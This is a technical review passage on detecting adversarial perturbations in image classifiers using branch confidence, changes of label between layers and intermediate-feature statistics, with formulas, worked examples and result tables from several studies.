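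Lu and colleagues therefore combined the pattern detector with a confidence rule. The rule divides the second-highest class probability by the highest. If "dog" has 60% and "cat" 15%, the ratio is 0.25. On CIFAR-10, they rejected any image with a ratio above 0.25, including 7.2% of clean images.

The rule rejected between 44% and 63% of images made to fool both the classifier and the pattern detector, depending on the attack. When the rule was used alongside another detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier, it rejected only 4.0% and 5.5% of the perturbed images for two of the four attacks, a smaller share than of the clean images. The classifier's average confidence in those perturbed images was about 96% and 97%, compared with 95% for clean images.

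The confidence rule was the same in both tests. It worked alongside the pattern detector because an attacker struggled to cause a confident error without also producing an abnormal pattern. Many attackers can avoid low confidence when it is the only signal checked, but checking it can catch the perturbed images that a feature detector is most likely to miss.

The softmax hides some of the evidence that an image was perturbed. If one of ten classes leads each of the others by 10 points before the softmax, its probability is 0.9996. If the lead is 30 points, the probability rounds to 1.0000. Scores this large might be far outside the range that clean images produce, yet the two probabilities are almost the same. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) concludes that some perturbed images could easily be identified by their unusually high class scores, but that the softmax masks this.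 *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes a threshold on the scores before the softmax. Such a detector could also flag a branch for being too certain, which the entropy rule never does, but it would still miss a confident error whose scores stay within the normal range.

### From the final output to the branches

These results on confidence come from the final output and apply only partly to branches. A branch uses the same softmax function, so it can also be confidently wrong if its features give the wrong class a high enough score relative to the other classes. But PGD on the final output alone does not directly optimize for such a score at an early branch.

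*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes the features of perturbed images as changing gradually from the correct class to the wrong one across the layers. If so, the rise and fall of entropy in the dog-and-cat table should also occur across a network's layers. A branch well before the change of label would still be confident and correct, a branch near it would be uncertain, and a branch well after it would be confident and wrong. An entropy detector at one fixed branch would therefore mainly catch images whose label changes near that depth. This is an inference from how the features move, and nobody appears to have tested it by measuring detection rates.

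An attack on all the outputs weakens even this signal, because it can push each branch past the point where two classes tie. FGSM on the joint loss, as Dymond and colleagues describe it, pushes the branches this way in a single step. PGD on the same loss can do so over many steps, but they did not test it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested branch confidence alone as a detector of perturbed images. Researchers have built detectors that use confidence from the final output and others that use features from the middle layers, according to the overview of earlier work in *GraphRectify* (2026). Recent entropy methods also do more than check branch confidence. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes measuring confidence entropy as a mask slides across the picture. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks entropy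 at eight depths in the middle layers, but in language models and for harmful prompts.

The closest recent test on images is again by Capelli and colleagues. Besides measuring the final confidence, they converted the features at 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 layers of the transformer into class probabilities. Their score measures how closely these probabilities match the usual pattern for the predicted class, so it can be low even when every layer is confident. Against PGD it reached an AUROC of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.87 on the transformer, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for the final confidence. The other layers clearly added information, but the result doesn't show that their confidence alone would have been enough to detect the perturbed images.

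Another option is to build branches that lose confidence on unfamiliar features. An ordinary branch multiplies the features by weights, so doubling the features roughly doubles the top class's lead over the others, and confidence can keep growing far from any training image. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaces ordinary branches with classifiers whose confidence in each class falls as the features move away from that class's training images. It places these classifiers on several layers, combines their outputs in a further classifier of the same kind, and rejects the image if that classifier's highest score is too low.

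*Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) combined this method with auxiliary networks that group the middle-layer features more tightly. On a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255, twice the common budget of 8/255, the combination achieved F1 scores between 77 and 89 out of 100 against four attacks, including FGSM, PGD and C&W. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every image in a test set with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images would give an F1 of 67. The confidence used for detection largely measures distance from the training data.

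## Does disagreement between layers reveal a perturbed image?

Flagging every image for which an early branch and the final output give different labels would raise far too many false alarms. In the six-branch network of Peng and colleagues, the first branch labelled 47% of clean test images correctly and the final output 91%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 44% of the images. The sixth branch reached 89%, so its minimum disagreement with the final output is only 2%. Clean images usually cause much less disagreement late in a network, so a change of label there is stronger evidence that something is wrong.

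Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, built a detector that weights each change of label between layers by how rare it is. They expected a perturbed image to resemble its original class in the first layers and the attacker's class in the last ones. Its label would then change at a depth where the labels of clean images have usually stopped changing.

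### The Katzir and Elovici detector

The method labels an image at each layer by comparing it with stored clean images whose correct labels are known. It does not change the classifier or train any branches.

1. The engineer runs clean images that the classifier didn't see in training through the network and records the output of every layer, counting the pixels as layer 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these outputs vary most, and the detector keeps the first 100. A layer with fewer than 100 outputs keeps all its dimensions.
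2. At each layer, the detector finds the five stored images closest to the new image and takes the most common label among them. This is k-nearest-neighbour classification with k = 5. Katzir and Elovici found that the choice of k made little difference.
3. For each layer i, the engineer estimates pᵢ, the share of clean images whose label at layer i differs from their label at layer i − 1.
4. For a new image, the detector adds ln pᵢ for every step at which the label changes and ln(1 − pᵢ) for every step at which it stays the same.
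5. If the total is below a cutoff, the detector flags the image.

With ŷᵢ for the label at layer i, the total is

$$LL(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \begin{cases} \ln p_i & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}_{i-1} \\ \ln (1-p_i) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_{i-1} \end{cases}$$

This is the log likelihood of the image's pattern of label changes, assuming that changes at different steps are independent. Suppose a small network has four steps, at which 40%, 20%, 5% and 2% of clean images change label.

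| Label changes at | Working | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No step | ln 0.6 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.98 | −0.8 |
| The first step | ln 0.4 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.98 | −1.2 |
| The first and second steps | ln 0.4 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.98 | −2.6 |
| The third step | ln 0.6 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.98 | −3.7 |
| The last step | ln 0.6 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.02 | −4.7 |

A single change at the last step counts for more than two changes near the start. With a cutoff of −3, the detector flags every image that changes label at the third or last step. If the steps are independent, that includes 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%, of clean images.

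In a real network, the steps are unlikely to be independent. For example, an image near the border between two classes may switch between them several times. Without independence, the total is not a true log probability, but it can still serve as a suspicion score because the engineer sets the cutoff from the scores that images actually get.

Katzir and Elovici choose the cutoff that detects the most C&W images without exceeding a chosen false positive rate. This is the highest cutoff that the clean images allow, so an engineer could set it without perturbed images. The published pseudocode estimates the change probabilities from the same images that serve as neighbours, so each image would count itself among its own five neighbours and give its correct label an extra vote at every layer. New clean images would therefore probably change label more often than the estimates suggest.

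The score also depends only on whether the label changes, not on which labels are involved. A change from "dog" to "cat" counts as much as one from "dog" to "truck". If the early layers mislabel a clean image and a late layer corrects it, the image gets the same score as a perturbed image whose label changes from correct to wrong at that layer.

### Results under the C&W attack

Katzir and Elovici tested the detector on two networks. The first had six layers and correctly labelled 99.1% of clean test images from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The second was a version of VGG16 for CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy. The detector labels an image at each of the 34 layers they counted in this second network.

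They attacked both networks with C&W, targeting a random wrong class for each image. Every attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, they used more search steps than on MNIST and required the wrong class to outscore the others by a margin.

The detector's AUROC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. As expected, clean images changed label less often towards the end of both networks. Perturbed CIFAR-10 images changed label much more often than clean ones through most of the network, so the detector did not have to rely on a single late change.

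On CIFAR-10, the researchers also found almost no correlation (0.009) between a perturbed image's log likelihood and the size of its perturbation. They took this as evidence that the detector responds to something inherent in perturbed images rather than a visible trace, and so should work against future attacks.

A near-zero correlation under C&W doesn't show that detection is independent of ε. Under C&W, a larger perturbation mostly means that the image started farther from the target class, and the target class ends up with roughly the same lead in every image. Raising ε in FGSM or PGD, by contrast, can push the image well past the point where the label changes.

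On CIFAR-10, the detector was more likely to raise a false alarm on clean images that the classifier mislabelled. The classifier mislabelled only 6.3% of images overall, but roughly 30% to 40% of the clean images that the detector flagged. If the detector flagged 10% of clean images, it would flag about half to two thirds of the mislabelled ones and about 7% of the correctly labelled ones. Like perturbed images, the mislabelled ones changed label often between layers, including in the last ten.

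When Katzir and Elovici left out the misclassified images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.92 to 0.95. If the set of perturbed images stayed the same, this difference indicates how well the detector separates perturbed images from ordinary errors. AUROC is an average over clean images, and

$$0.937 \times 0.95 + 0.063 \times 0.50 \approx 0.92$$

The detector's AUROC for separating misclassified clean images from perturbed ones must therefore have been around 0.5, meaning it could hardly tell them apart.

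### Lower scores at ε = 0.3

Dymond and colleagues list later figures for the same detector next to their own results under FGSM at ε = 0.3. The later figures are an AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on CIFAR-100. They took both from *Detecting adversarial samples for deep learning models*, a 2022 comparison by Shigeng Zhang and colleagues. Their table doesn't give the network or the attack settings, so any explanation of the drop is an inference.

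The perturbed images do not seem to have been hard to detect in general. In the same column, four other detectors score between 0.90 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.98 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100. The images apparently differed clearly from clean ones, but changes in their labels between layers didn't reveal the difference well.

One likely reason is the size of the perturbation. At ε = 0.3, FGSM makes a plainly visible change, which probably disturbs the first layers as much as the last. The nearest neighbours may then belong to a wrong class from the start. If the image keeps the same wrong label through every layer, it would score −0.8 in the four-step example, the best score possible. If the label changes only at the first step, the score is −1.2, still far from suspicious. The detector works best when a perturbation is small enough to leave the early labels intact, which fits the good results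 under C&W.

The number of classes probably matters too. A change at step i lowers the log likelihood by

$$\ln \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

compared with no change. This is 3.9 when 2% of clean images change label at that step, 1.4 when 20% do, and only 0.4 when 40% do. At 50% it is zero, and above 50% it becomes negative, so that changing label makes an image look more normal than keeping it. With 100 similar classes, nearest-neighbour labels are likely to be unreliable in the early layers, and neighbouring layers could easily disagree about more than half of the clean images. An AUROC of 0.51 could then result from steps that carry almost no information and a few that count in the wrong direction.

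CIFAR-100 classifiers also make more errors on clean images, and this detector tends to flag such errors as attacks, but that can explain only part of the drop. The VGG-16 network in *Shallow-Deep Networks* labels 70.9% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If the detector still had an AUROC of 0.95 on those images and 0.5 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be about 0.82, far above 0.51.

### Which attacks make neighbouring layers disagree?

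Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, tested a related detector against many more kinds of attack. They froze a trained classifier and trained a small branch (a single layer and a softmax) on each of its layers. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they joined the two branches' class probabilities into one list. They then trained a one-class support vector machine on the lists from clean images. It learns a boundary around those lists and treats anything outside it as unusual.

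Because this detector uses the full class probabilities, it can learn which changes are normal. Ma and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might detect wings, teeth and fur and assign the highest probability to "bat", and the next layer might correct this to "bird". A change from "dog" to "bird" would be much less plausible. Katzir and Elovici's score is the same for both changes if they occur at the same step.

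*NIC* combines this comparison with a second check, in which another set of one-class models flags raw activations at each layer that clean images rarely produce. A final one-class model combines all the results. The researchers also tested each check alone. Their attacks included FGSM, BIM and three versions of C&W, which respectively minimize the overall size of the change, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the number of pixel values changed. They ran each C&W version with two choices of target class. The table gives detection rates, with a range where the two choices differed.

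| | CIFAR-10, layer comparison | CIFAR-10, activation check | ImageNet, layer comparison | ImageNet, activation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52% | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| BIM | 64% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| C&W, smallest maximum change | 63–68% | 100% | 49–53% | 99–100% |
| C&W, smallest overall change | 89% | 82–88% | 84–86% | 90–92% |
| C&W, fewest pixel values | 98–100% | 63–68% | 100% | 12–29% |
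| Clean images flagged | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Each detection rate comes from 100 perturbed images, so a rate near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The difference between the attacks is much larger. Comparing neighbouring layers caught nearly all images in which C&W had changed only a few pixel values, but it missed about half of the FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and more than two thirds on ImageNet.

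Ma and colleagues attribute this to which layers each attack disturbs. FGSM, BIM and the C&W version that keeps the largest change small alter many pixel values slightly, which gives the first few layers an unusual distribution of activations. But branches on those layers have only primitive features to work with, and their labels and probabilities are too poor for a useful comparison. An attack that makes large changes to a few pixel values affects fewer activations in the early layers, but it activates a different set of neurons in later layers, where the branches' predictions are better.

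This supports the idea that the Katzir and Elovici detector performed poorly at ε = 0.3 because it used only labels, while most of the evidence of FGSM was in the activations. However, the two experiments used different networks and different methods of labeling a layer. Ma and colleagues took their attack settings from an earlier detector and do not state the ε they used for FGSM, so their results can't show the perturbation size at which comparing layers starts to fail.

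With both checks, *NIC* detected all the FGSM and BIM images on CIFAR-10 and between 96% and 100% of the images from the C&W version with the smallest overall change. Its lowest detection rate was 91%, for DeepFool. It flagged 3.8% of clean images, which equals the sum of the two checks' separate false positive rates. On ImageNet, the false positive rate was between 7.2% and 14.6%, depending on the network.

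The 2025 score by Capelli and colleagues, which also uses class probabilities from many layers, did far better than 0.51 on CIFAR-100. So having 100 classes doesn't by itself prevent layers from providing useful evidence, although the attack and the budget were different.

### Disagreement as a sign of ordinary error

Layers can disagree strongly about an unaltered image. *Shallow-Deep Networks* examined such cases in a VGG-16 network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The researchers froze the network and added six branches, the first after about 15% of the computation and the last after about 90%.

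The final output mislabelled 41% of the clean test images. In almost two out of five of these errors (16 of the 41 percentage points), at least one earlier branch had given the correct label. The paper calls this the destructive effect of overthinking, and it happened in up to half of all errors across the paper's networks and datasets. In one example, the first branch recognised a banana from its general shape, but the final output labelled it ice cream based on the exposed top of the fruit.

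An ordinary attack on the final output often produces the same pattern. A detector that uses only the labels cannot distinguish a change caused by an attacker from one caused by a misleading detail in the picture.

The researchers built a score for these ordinary errors, which they call confusion. It measures how far the final output's class probabilities are from those of each branch:

$$D_i(x) = \lVert F_{\text{final}}(x) - F_i(x) \rVert_1$$

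F_final(x) and Fᵢ(x) are the lists of probabilities from the final output and from branch i. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean that one takes the difference for each class, drops the minus signs and adds up the results. The distance is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if they have no class in common. The confusion score adds the distances over all N branches and puts the sum on a standard scale:

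$$\text{confusion}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sum over the training images. Suppose the final output gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. A branch that gives "cat" 0.2 and "dog" 0.8 is at a distance of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Another branch gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. It agrees on the label but still adds 0.6, because it is less certain. If μ is 1.2 and σ is 0.4, the total of 2.0 becomes a score of 2, which means that the image is two standard deviations more confusing than the average training image.

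On the Tiny ImageNet test images, the average confusion score was −0.29 for correct final labels and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the wrong labels had a lower score than the average correct label. The final output's confidence was a weaker sign of error, since 24% of the wrong labels had higher confidence than the average correct one. These percentages are the shares of errors that a threshold set at the average for correct labels would miss. Such a threshold would probably also flag a large share of the correct labels, so neither percentage is a realistic miss rate for practical use.

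The score gives every branch the same weight, which is a disadvantage compared with Katzir and Elovici's score. A large distance at the first branch, which is weak and often far from the final output, counts as much as one at the sixth, where large distances are much rarer. Subtracting the average corrects for the typical size of the early distances but not for how much they vary between clean images.

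The paper tested the confusion score only on ordinary errors, and its experiments include no images perturbed with FGSM, PGD or C&W. They do include a backdoor, a hidden rule built into a network during training. The backdoored VGG-16 labelled almost any CIFAR-10 image "dog" if it had a small white square in the bottom right corner. With the square present, accuracy was 87% at the fourth branch, 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final output. Such a late and sudden loss of the correct label should produce high confusion, but the researchers didn't use the score here. Instead, they let each image exit at the first branch whose confidence was above 0.8, which raised accuracy on images with the square to 84%.

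*NIC* tested layer comparison as a detector of backdoors, and Ma and colleagues found that it caught every backdoor image. In a backdoored face recogniser, one altered photograph had a probability of 0.87 for the correct person at layer 17 and 0.93 for the attacker's chosen person at layer 18. Clean photographs hardly ever produced such a jump. But the attacker had changed the network's weights at particular layers, which concentrates the switch in one place. A small perturbation of the pixels leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect can build up over many layers.

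*DISSECTOR* (Wang, 2020) also used classifiers at several layers, to recognise inputs that a network can't handle reliably. Its average AUROC was 0.89 for this main task and 0.998 for adversarial inputs, and it added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of running time. The abstract doesn't specify the attacks or ε behind the 0.998, so that figure can't be compared with the Katzir and Elovici detector's 0.79 and 0.51. If both averages come from similar networks, the attacked images were easier to recognise than the ordinary inputs on which the networks failed. Katzir and Elovici's results suggest the same, because their detector separated C&W images well from correctly labelled images but could barely separate them from ordinary errors.

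## Do measurements of a layer's features work better than its confidence?

A branch reduces hundreds or thousands of features to a handful of class probabilities, and most changes in the features can get lost on the way. Take the simplest kind of branch, a single linear layer, and attach it to the last 512 features of a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. It computes ten class scores from the features h:

$$z = W h + b$$

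A change Δh in the features leaves every score as it was if

$$W\,\Delta h = 0$$

This is a set of ten equations with 512 unknowns, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Softmax adds one more direction, because raising all ten scores by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. A perturbation could therefore move the features far from those of any clean image while the label, confidence and entropy stay exactly the same.

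The lost information is often useful, as Ma and colleagues found when they checked raw activations under FGSM. But clean images also differ from one another in these extra directions, so a detector needs a description of normal features. That description can come from stored training images, small networks trained on clean images, or the classifier's own weights.

### Distance to the training images

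Dymond and colleagues use the training images. Their system takes the features of a new image x at branch b and measures how far they are from the features of the training images at the same branch. The score is the distance to the 50th nearest one:

$$d_b(x) = \lVert h_b(x) - h_b(x_{(50)}) \rVert$$

Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first keeps a few odd training images from making an unusual image look normal. In a test with images from other datasets as the unusual ones, increasing the number from 1 to 150 raised the AUROC only slightly, with the clearest benefit at the first branch.

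To set the limit δ for each branch, they fit a bell curve to the distances of clean validation images and take a percentile of it, between the 90th and the 100th. They combine this limit with the entropy threshold λ used for early stopping. At each branch in turn:

1. If the entropy is below λ, the image exits with the branch's label.
2. Otherwise, if the distance is above δ, the system rejects the image and the network stops.
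3. Otherwise, the image continues to the next branch.

An image that meets neither condition at any output gets the last output's label. Suppose λ is 0.3, and δ is 0.96 at the first branch and 0.94 at the second. An image with an entropy of 0.9 and a distance of 0.955 at the first branch continues to the second. If its entropy there is 0.6 and its distance is 0.95, the system rejects it without running the remaining layers.

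The limits apply at every output, so false alarms add up. With four outputs and δ at the 99th percentile, as many as 4% of clean images could exceed the limit at one or more outputs, although many of them will already have exited through the entropy check. Because entropy is never negative, setting λ to zero would prevent confidently mislabelled images from exiting before the distance check, but it would also prevent any clean image from exiting early.

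The published AUROCs are for the distance without the entropy check. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the first branch reached 0.96, well above Katzir and Elovici's label-change detector, though detection was weak at small ε. The same comparison included three older detectors that also measure features. The one that uses their density reached 0.90, the one that uses their local dimensionality reached 0.95, and the one that uses their distance from each class average reached 1.00.

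A large distance doesn't show that anyone has tampered with an image. The same rule separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from four other datasets with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 at the final output. Dymond and colleagues intended the rule to reject anything the network can't classify, whatever the reason.

### Predicting late features from early ones

A distance rule can miss a perturbed image whose features fall among those of clean images from the wrong class. Another approach is to check whether an image's late features match those expected from its early features. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) call their version layer regression.

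They reason that an attacker wants a small change in the pixels to cause a large change in the output, so the first layer's features should stay close to those of the clean image while the last layer's features move far away. Suppose a function f predicts the late features from the early ones and is stable, meaning that a small change in its input causes only a small change in its prediction. For a perturbed image, f will predict roughly the late features of the clean original. The actual late features are far from that prediction, so the error is large.

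For example, suppose an image has two late features with values 2.0 and 0.5, and f predicts 1.9 and 0.6. The mean squared error is 0.01. After an attack, the prediction changes slightly to 1.8 and 0.7, but the actual features become 0.4 and 2.2, so the error rises to about 2.1.

The researchers present the first step as a conjecture. Their inequality compares the raw change in the first layer's activations with the raw change in the class probabilities. These are on different scales, and a probability can't change by more than 1, so the inequality could fail for a trivial reason. They also tested the idea on a ResNet-50 under PGD using relative changes, which avoid this problem, and the late layer did change more.

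Predicting the end of a deep network from its first layer alone is difficult, so the practical detector takes its input from several layers. The engineer picks three, cuts a slice out of each one's features and joins the slices into one list v(x). A small network m with two hidden layers learns to predict the features aₙ₋₁(x) just before the class scores. The suspicion score is the prediction error:

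$$s(x) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(m(v(x)),\; a_{n-1}(x)\big)$$

The choice of layers involves a tradeoff. Early layers barely change under attack but make prediction harder, whereas late layers make prediction easy but have already absorbed the perturbation. Mumcu and Yilmaz tried four choices on CIFAR-100 with DeiT, a vision transformer:

| Input to the small network | AUROC under PGD | AUROC under PIF |
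|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Layers 5, 6 and 7 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Layers 8, 13 and 17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last attention layer | 0.57 | 0.52 |

PIF is an iterative attack that works on patches of the image. The choice of layers matters a great deal here, and the researchers used layers 5, 6 and 7 of DeiT in their main CIFAR-100 test. The small network trains only on clean images, but the researchers used results on perturbed images to help choose the layers.

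The main test covered three convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) and three transformers (ViT, DeiT and LeViT) on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The researchers attacked each network with seven methods, including BIM, PGD and several newer attacks designed to carry over between networks. They used each attack's default settings, including ε = 8/255 for PGD. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector.

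Layer regression had an average AUROC of 0.99 on ImageNet, 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 overall. Its lowest result among the 84 combinations was 0.85, for ViT on CIFAR-100. The test included only successful attacks and excluded clean images that the classifier mislabelled, which were very hard to distinguish from attacks using Katzir and Elovici's detector.

The best of six earlier low-cost methods averaged 0.64, but they were weak competition. Five of them alter the image, for example by JPEG compression, to remove a perturbation before classification. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned these into detectors by flagging an image if its label changed. Such a detector gives only a yes or a no, and its AUROC is

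$$\frac{1 + \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.64 therefore means that the detection rate was only 28 percentage points above the false alarm rate. The AUROC was often below 0.5, which means that compression or smoothing changed the labels of clean images more often than those of perturbed ones. This is probably because these attacks push an image so far into the wrong class that its label is more stable than a clean image's. The AUROC of the sixth method, feature squeezing, fell as low as 0.01.

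Two detectors that need more computation did better in a smaller test with 1,000 images and three networks. VLAD compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, and averaged 0.88. EPS-AD uses an image-generating diffusion model and averaged 0.99, the same as layer regression. Layer regression was much faster, taking 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card, compared with 3.0 seconds for EPS-AD. The paper gives the speed-up as 1.3 million times, but its timings imply about 7,500.

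### Large changes at a few layers

Layer regression produces one error for the whole network. The method in *A Few Large Shifts* produces one for each of many layers, on the assumption that a perturbation does most of its damage at a few steps between them. With D_k for the number of features in layer k, the assumption is that at those few steps

$$\frac{1}{D_{k+1}}\lVert h_{k+1}(x') - h_{k+1}(x)\rVert^2 \;\gg\; \frac{1}{D_k}\lVert h_k(x') - h_k(x)\rVert^2$$

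and that at all other steps the two sides are about equal. A detector never has the clean original x to compare with, so the researchers built two indirect tests.

**Recovery testing** runs the prediction backwards. For each middle layer k, a small network R_k learns from clean images to reconstruct that layer's features from those of the last layer before the class scores, h_L. Its error on a new image is

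$$E_k(x) = \lVert h_k(x) - R_k(h_L(x))\rVert^2$$

If a perturbation causes a jump between layer k and the end, the late features no longer match the earlier ones, and the reconstruction fails. The score combines the average error Ē with a measure of how concentrated the errors are:

$$RT(x) = \big(\ln n - H(q)\big)\,\ln \bar{E}$$

Here n is the number of reconstructed layers, q is the list of errors after a softmax, and H is the entropy. The first factor is zero when all layers have the same error and grows as the error concentrates in one layer. For example, three layers with errors of 2, 2 and 2 have a score of 0. With errors of 1, 1 and 4, the average is still 2, but the score rises to 0.51. The formula works as intended only if the average error is above 1. Below that, its logarithm is negative, so a more concentrated error lowers the score.

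**Logit-layer testing** covers the step from the last features to the class scores, or logits, which have no later layer to reconstruct them from. The engineer trains up to six mild image transformations W_g on clean images, so that they disturb the features but hardly affect the prediction. For a new image, the detector applies each transformation and measures two things:

- Δh_g is the average squared change in the features.
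- Δℓ_g is the squared distance between the new class probabilities and a list with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 for all others. If "cat" was the label and the transformed image gets 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", Δℓ_g is 0.02. If it gets 0.3 and 0.7, Δℓ_g is 0.98.

The score is the average over the G transformations, with H(p) for the entropy of the original output:

$$LT(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \ln \frac{H(p(x))\,\Delta\ell_g(x)}{\Delta h_g(x)}$$

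This test is partly a confidence measure, because its score is high when the classifier is already uncertain and a small change in the features is enough to change its prediction. This is the case for an image just across the boundary of the wrong class. PGD can push an image well past the boundary, where the entropy and Δℓ_g are both small and the score may be unusually low.

The fused score deals with both directions. For each test, the detector finds what share of clean images score lower, converts this share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, and squares it. It then adds the two squares:

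$$RLT(x) = \Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(F_{RT}(RT(x))\big)\Big]^2 + \Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(F_{LT}(LT(x))\big)\Big]^2$$

F gives the share of clean images with a lower score, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share to a standard normal value. An image exactly in the middle on the logit test gets 1.96² + 0² = 3.84 if its recovery score is either higher or lower than those of 97.5% of clean images. The average for clean images is 2.

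The researchers tested a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, against attackers who didn't know about the detector. They set ε to 0.05 (about 13/255) for FGSM and 0.02 (about 5/255) for PGD. Square Attack changes square regions of the image and needs no gradients. The table also includes two earlier detectors, BEYOND and deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN). BEYOND uses a separate large network, trained without labels, to compare altered copies of the image. DkNN compares the image with stored examples at several layers. All figures are AUROCs.

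| Data and attack | Recovery | Logit layer | Fused | BEYOND | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
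| ImageNet, PGD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, C&W | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The two tests compensate for each other's weaknesses in most rows, but for C&W on ImageNet, fusing them did worse than using either test alone. The poor results for DkNN on CIFAR-10 fit what Dymond and colleagues found for nearest neighbours at small ε, although the methods and networks differ.

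The evidence for the underlying assumption is less clear than the detection results. The researchers plotted how the reconstruction errors were distributed across the layers. Some attacks produced sharp peaks, while PGD and Square Attack produced smoother curves like those of clean images. The researchers concluded that these two attacks mostly affect the step to the class scores. But a reconstruction error is only an indirect sign of a shift, and the softmax exaggerates differences between layers. Comparing each perturbed image with its clean original at every layer would have tested the assumption directly.

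### What these detectors need

None of the three detectors trains on perturbed images, but attack results influenced the settings of the last two. Mumcu and Yilmaz experimented with which layers to use, and *A Few Large Shifts* picked the first layer separately for each of its two tests to get the best results. Using the same first layer for both tests lowered the average AUROC by about one percentage point, and by up to 3.6 points for PGD.

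| Detector | What the engineer stores | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the 50th neighbour | Features of all training images, at every branch | A search through them at each branch the image reaches |
| Layer regression | One small network | One run of that network |
| Recovery and logit-layer tests | A small network for each reconstructed layer, and the transformations | One run of each small network, and another run of the classifier for each transformation |

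The memory and computation that the distance rule needs depend on the size of the training set. With 50,000 training images and 512 features of four bytes each, a branch needs about 100 megabytes. A plain search takes about 26 million multiplications, compared with roughly 550 million for the whole ResNet18 in Dymond and colleagues' experiments. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features, the distance rule would need about 10 gigabytes and 2.6 billion multiplications. An approximate search would take less computation.

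The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* adds 2.6 million parameters to the ResNet-110, about one and a half times as many as the classifier has. It is still smaller than competing detectors such as BEYOND, which adds 20.6 million. It can also use a single transformation, which detected attacks about as well as four did.

### Features and confidence on the same network

High AUROCs for feature detectors don't show whether features work better than confidence, because the networks and attacks differ from study to study. Dymond and colleagues measured both entropy and distance at the same branches but calculated AUROCs only for distance. Ma and colleagues compared class probabilities with raw activations in the same classifiers, and which did better depended on the attack.

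A master's thesis from the University of Bologna makes a more direct comparison, although with the confidence of the final output and not of a branch. Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, studied two wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, one with 28 layers and one with 70. The detector relies on a singular value decomposition of a layer's weights. This splits the layer's input into perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly the layer passes them on. The score, called tail energy, is the part of the input h that lies in the last 100 of the d directions vᵢ:

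$$T(x) = \sum_{i=d-99}^{d} \big(v_i \cdot h(x)\big)^2$$

The layer passes these directions on only weakly, so they are similar to the directions with WΔh = 0, which have no effect on a branch's scores. The engineer computes the directions from the weights, so clean images are needed only to set the threshold.

Rezaei used the four attacks in AutoAttack: APGD-CE, a version of PGD that raises the loss; APGD-T, which aims for particular wrong classes; FAB-T, which looks for a small change that moves the image into another class; and Square Attack. The table gives the results for networks without defensive training.

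| Attack | Typical confidence in the wrong label | AUROC of tail energy, 28 layers | AUROC of tail energy, 70 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Close to 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| APGD-T | Low | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| FAB-T | Low | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Square | Low | 0.55 | 0.53 |

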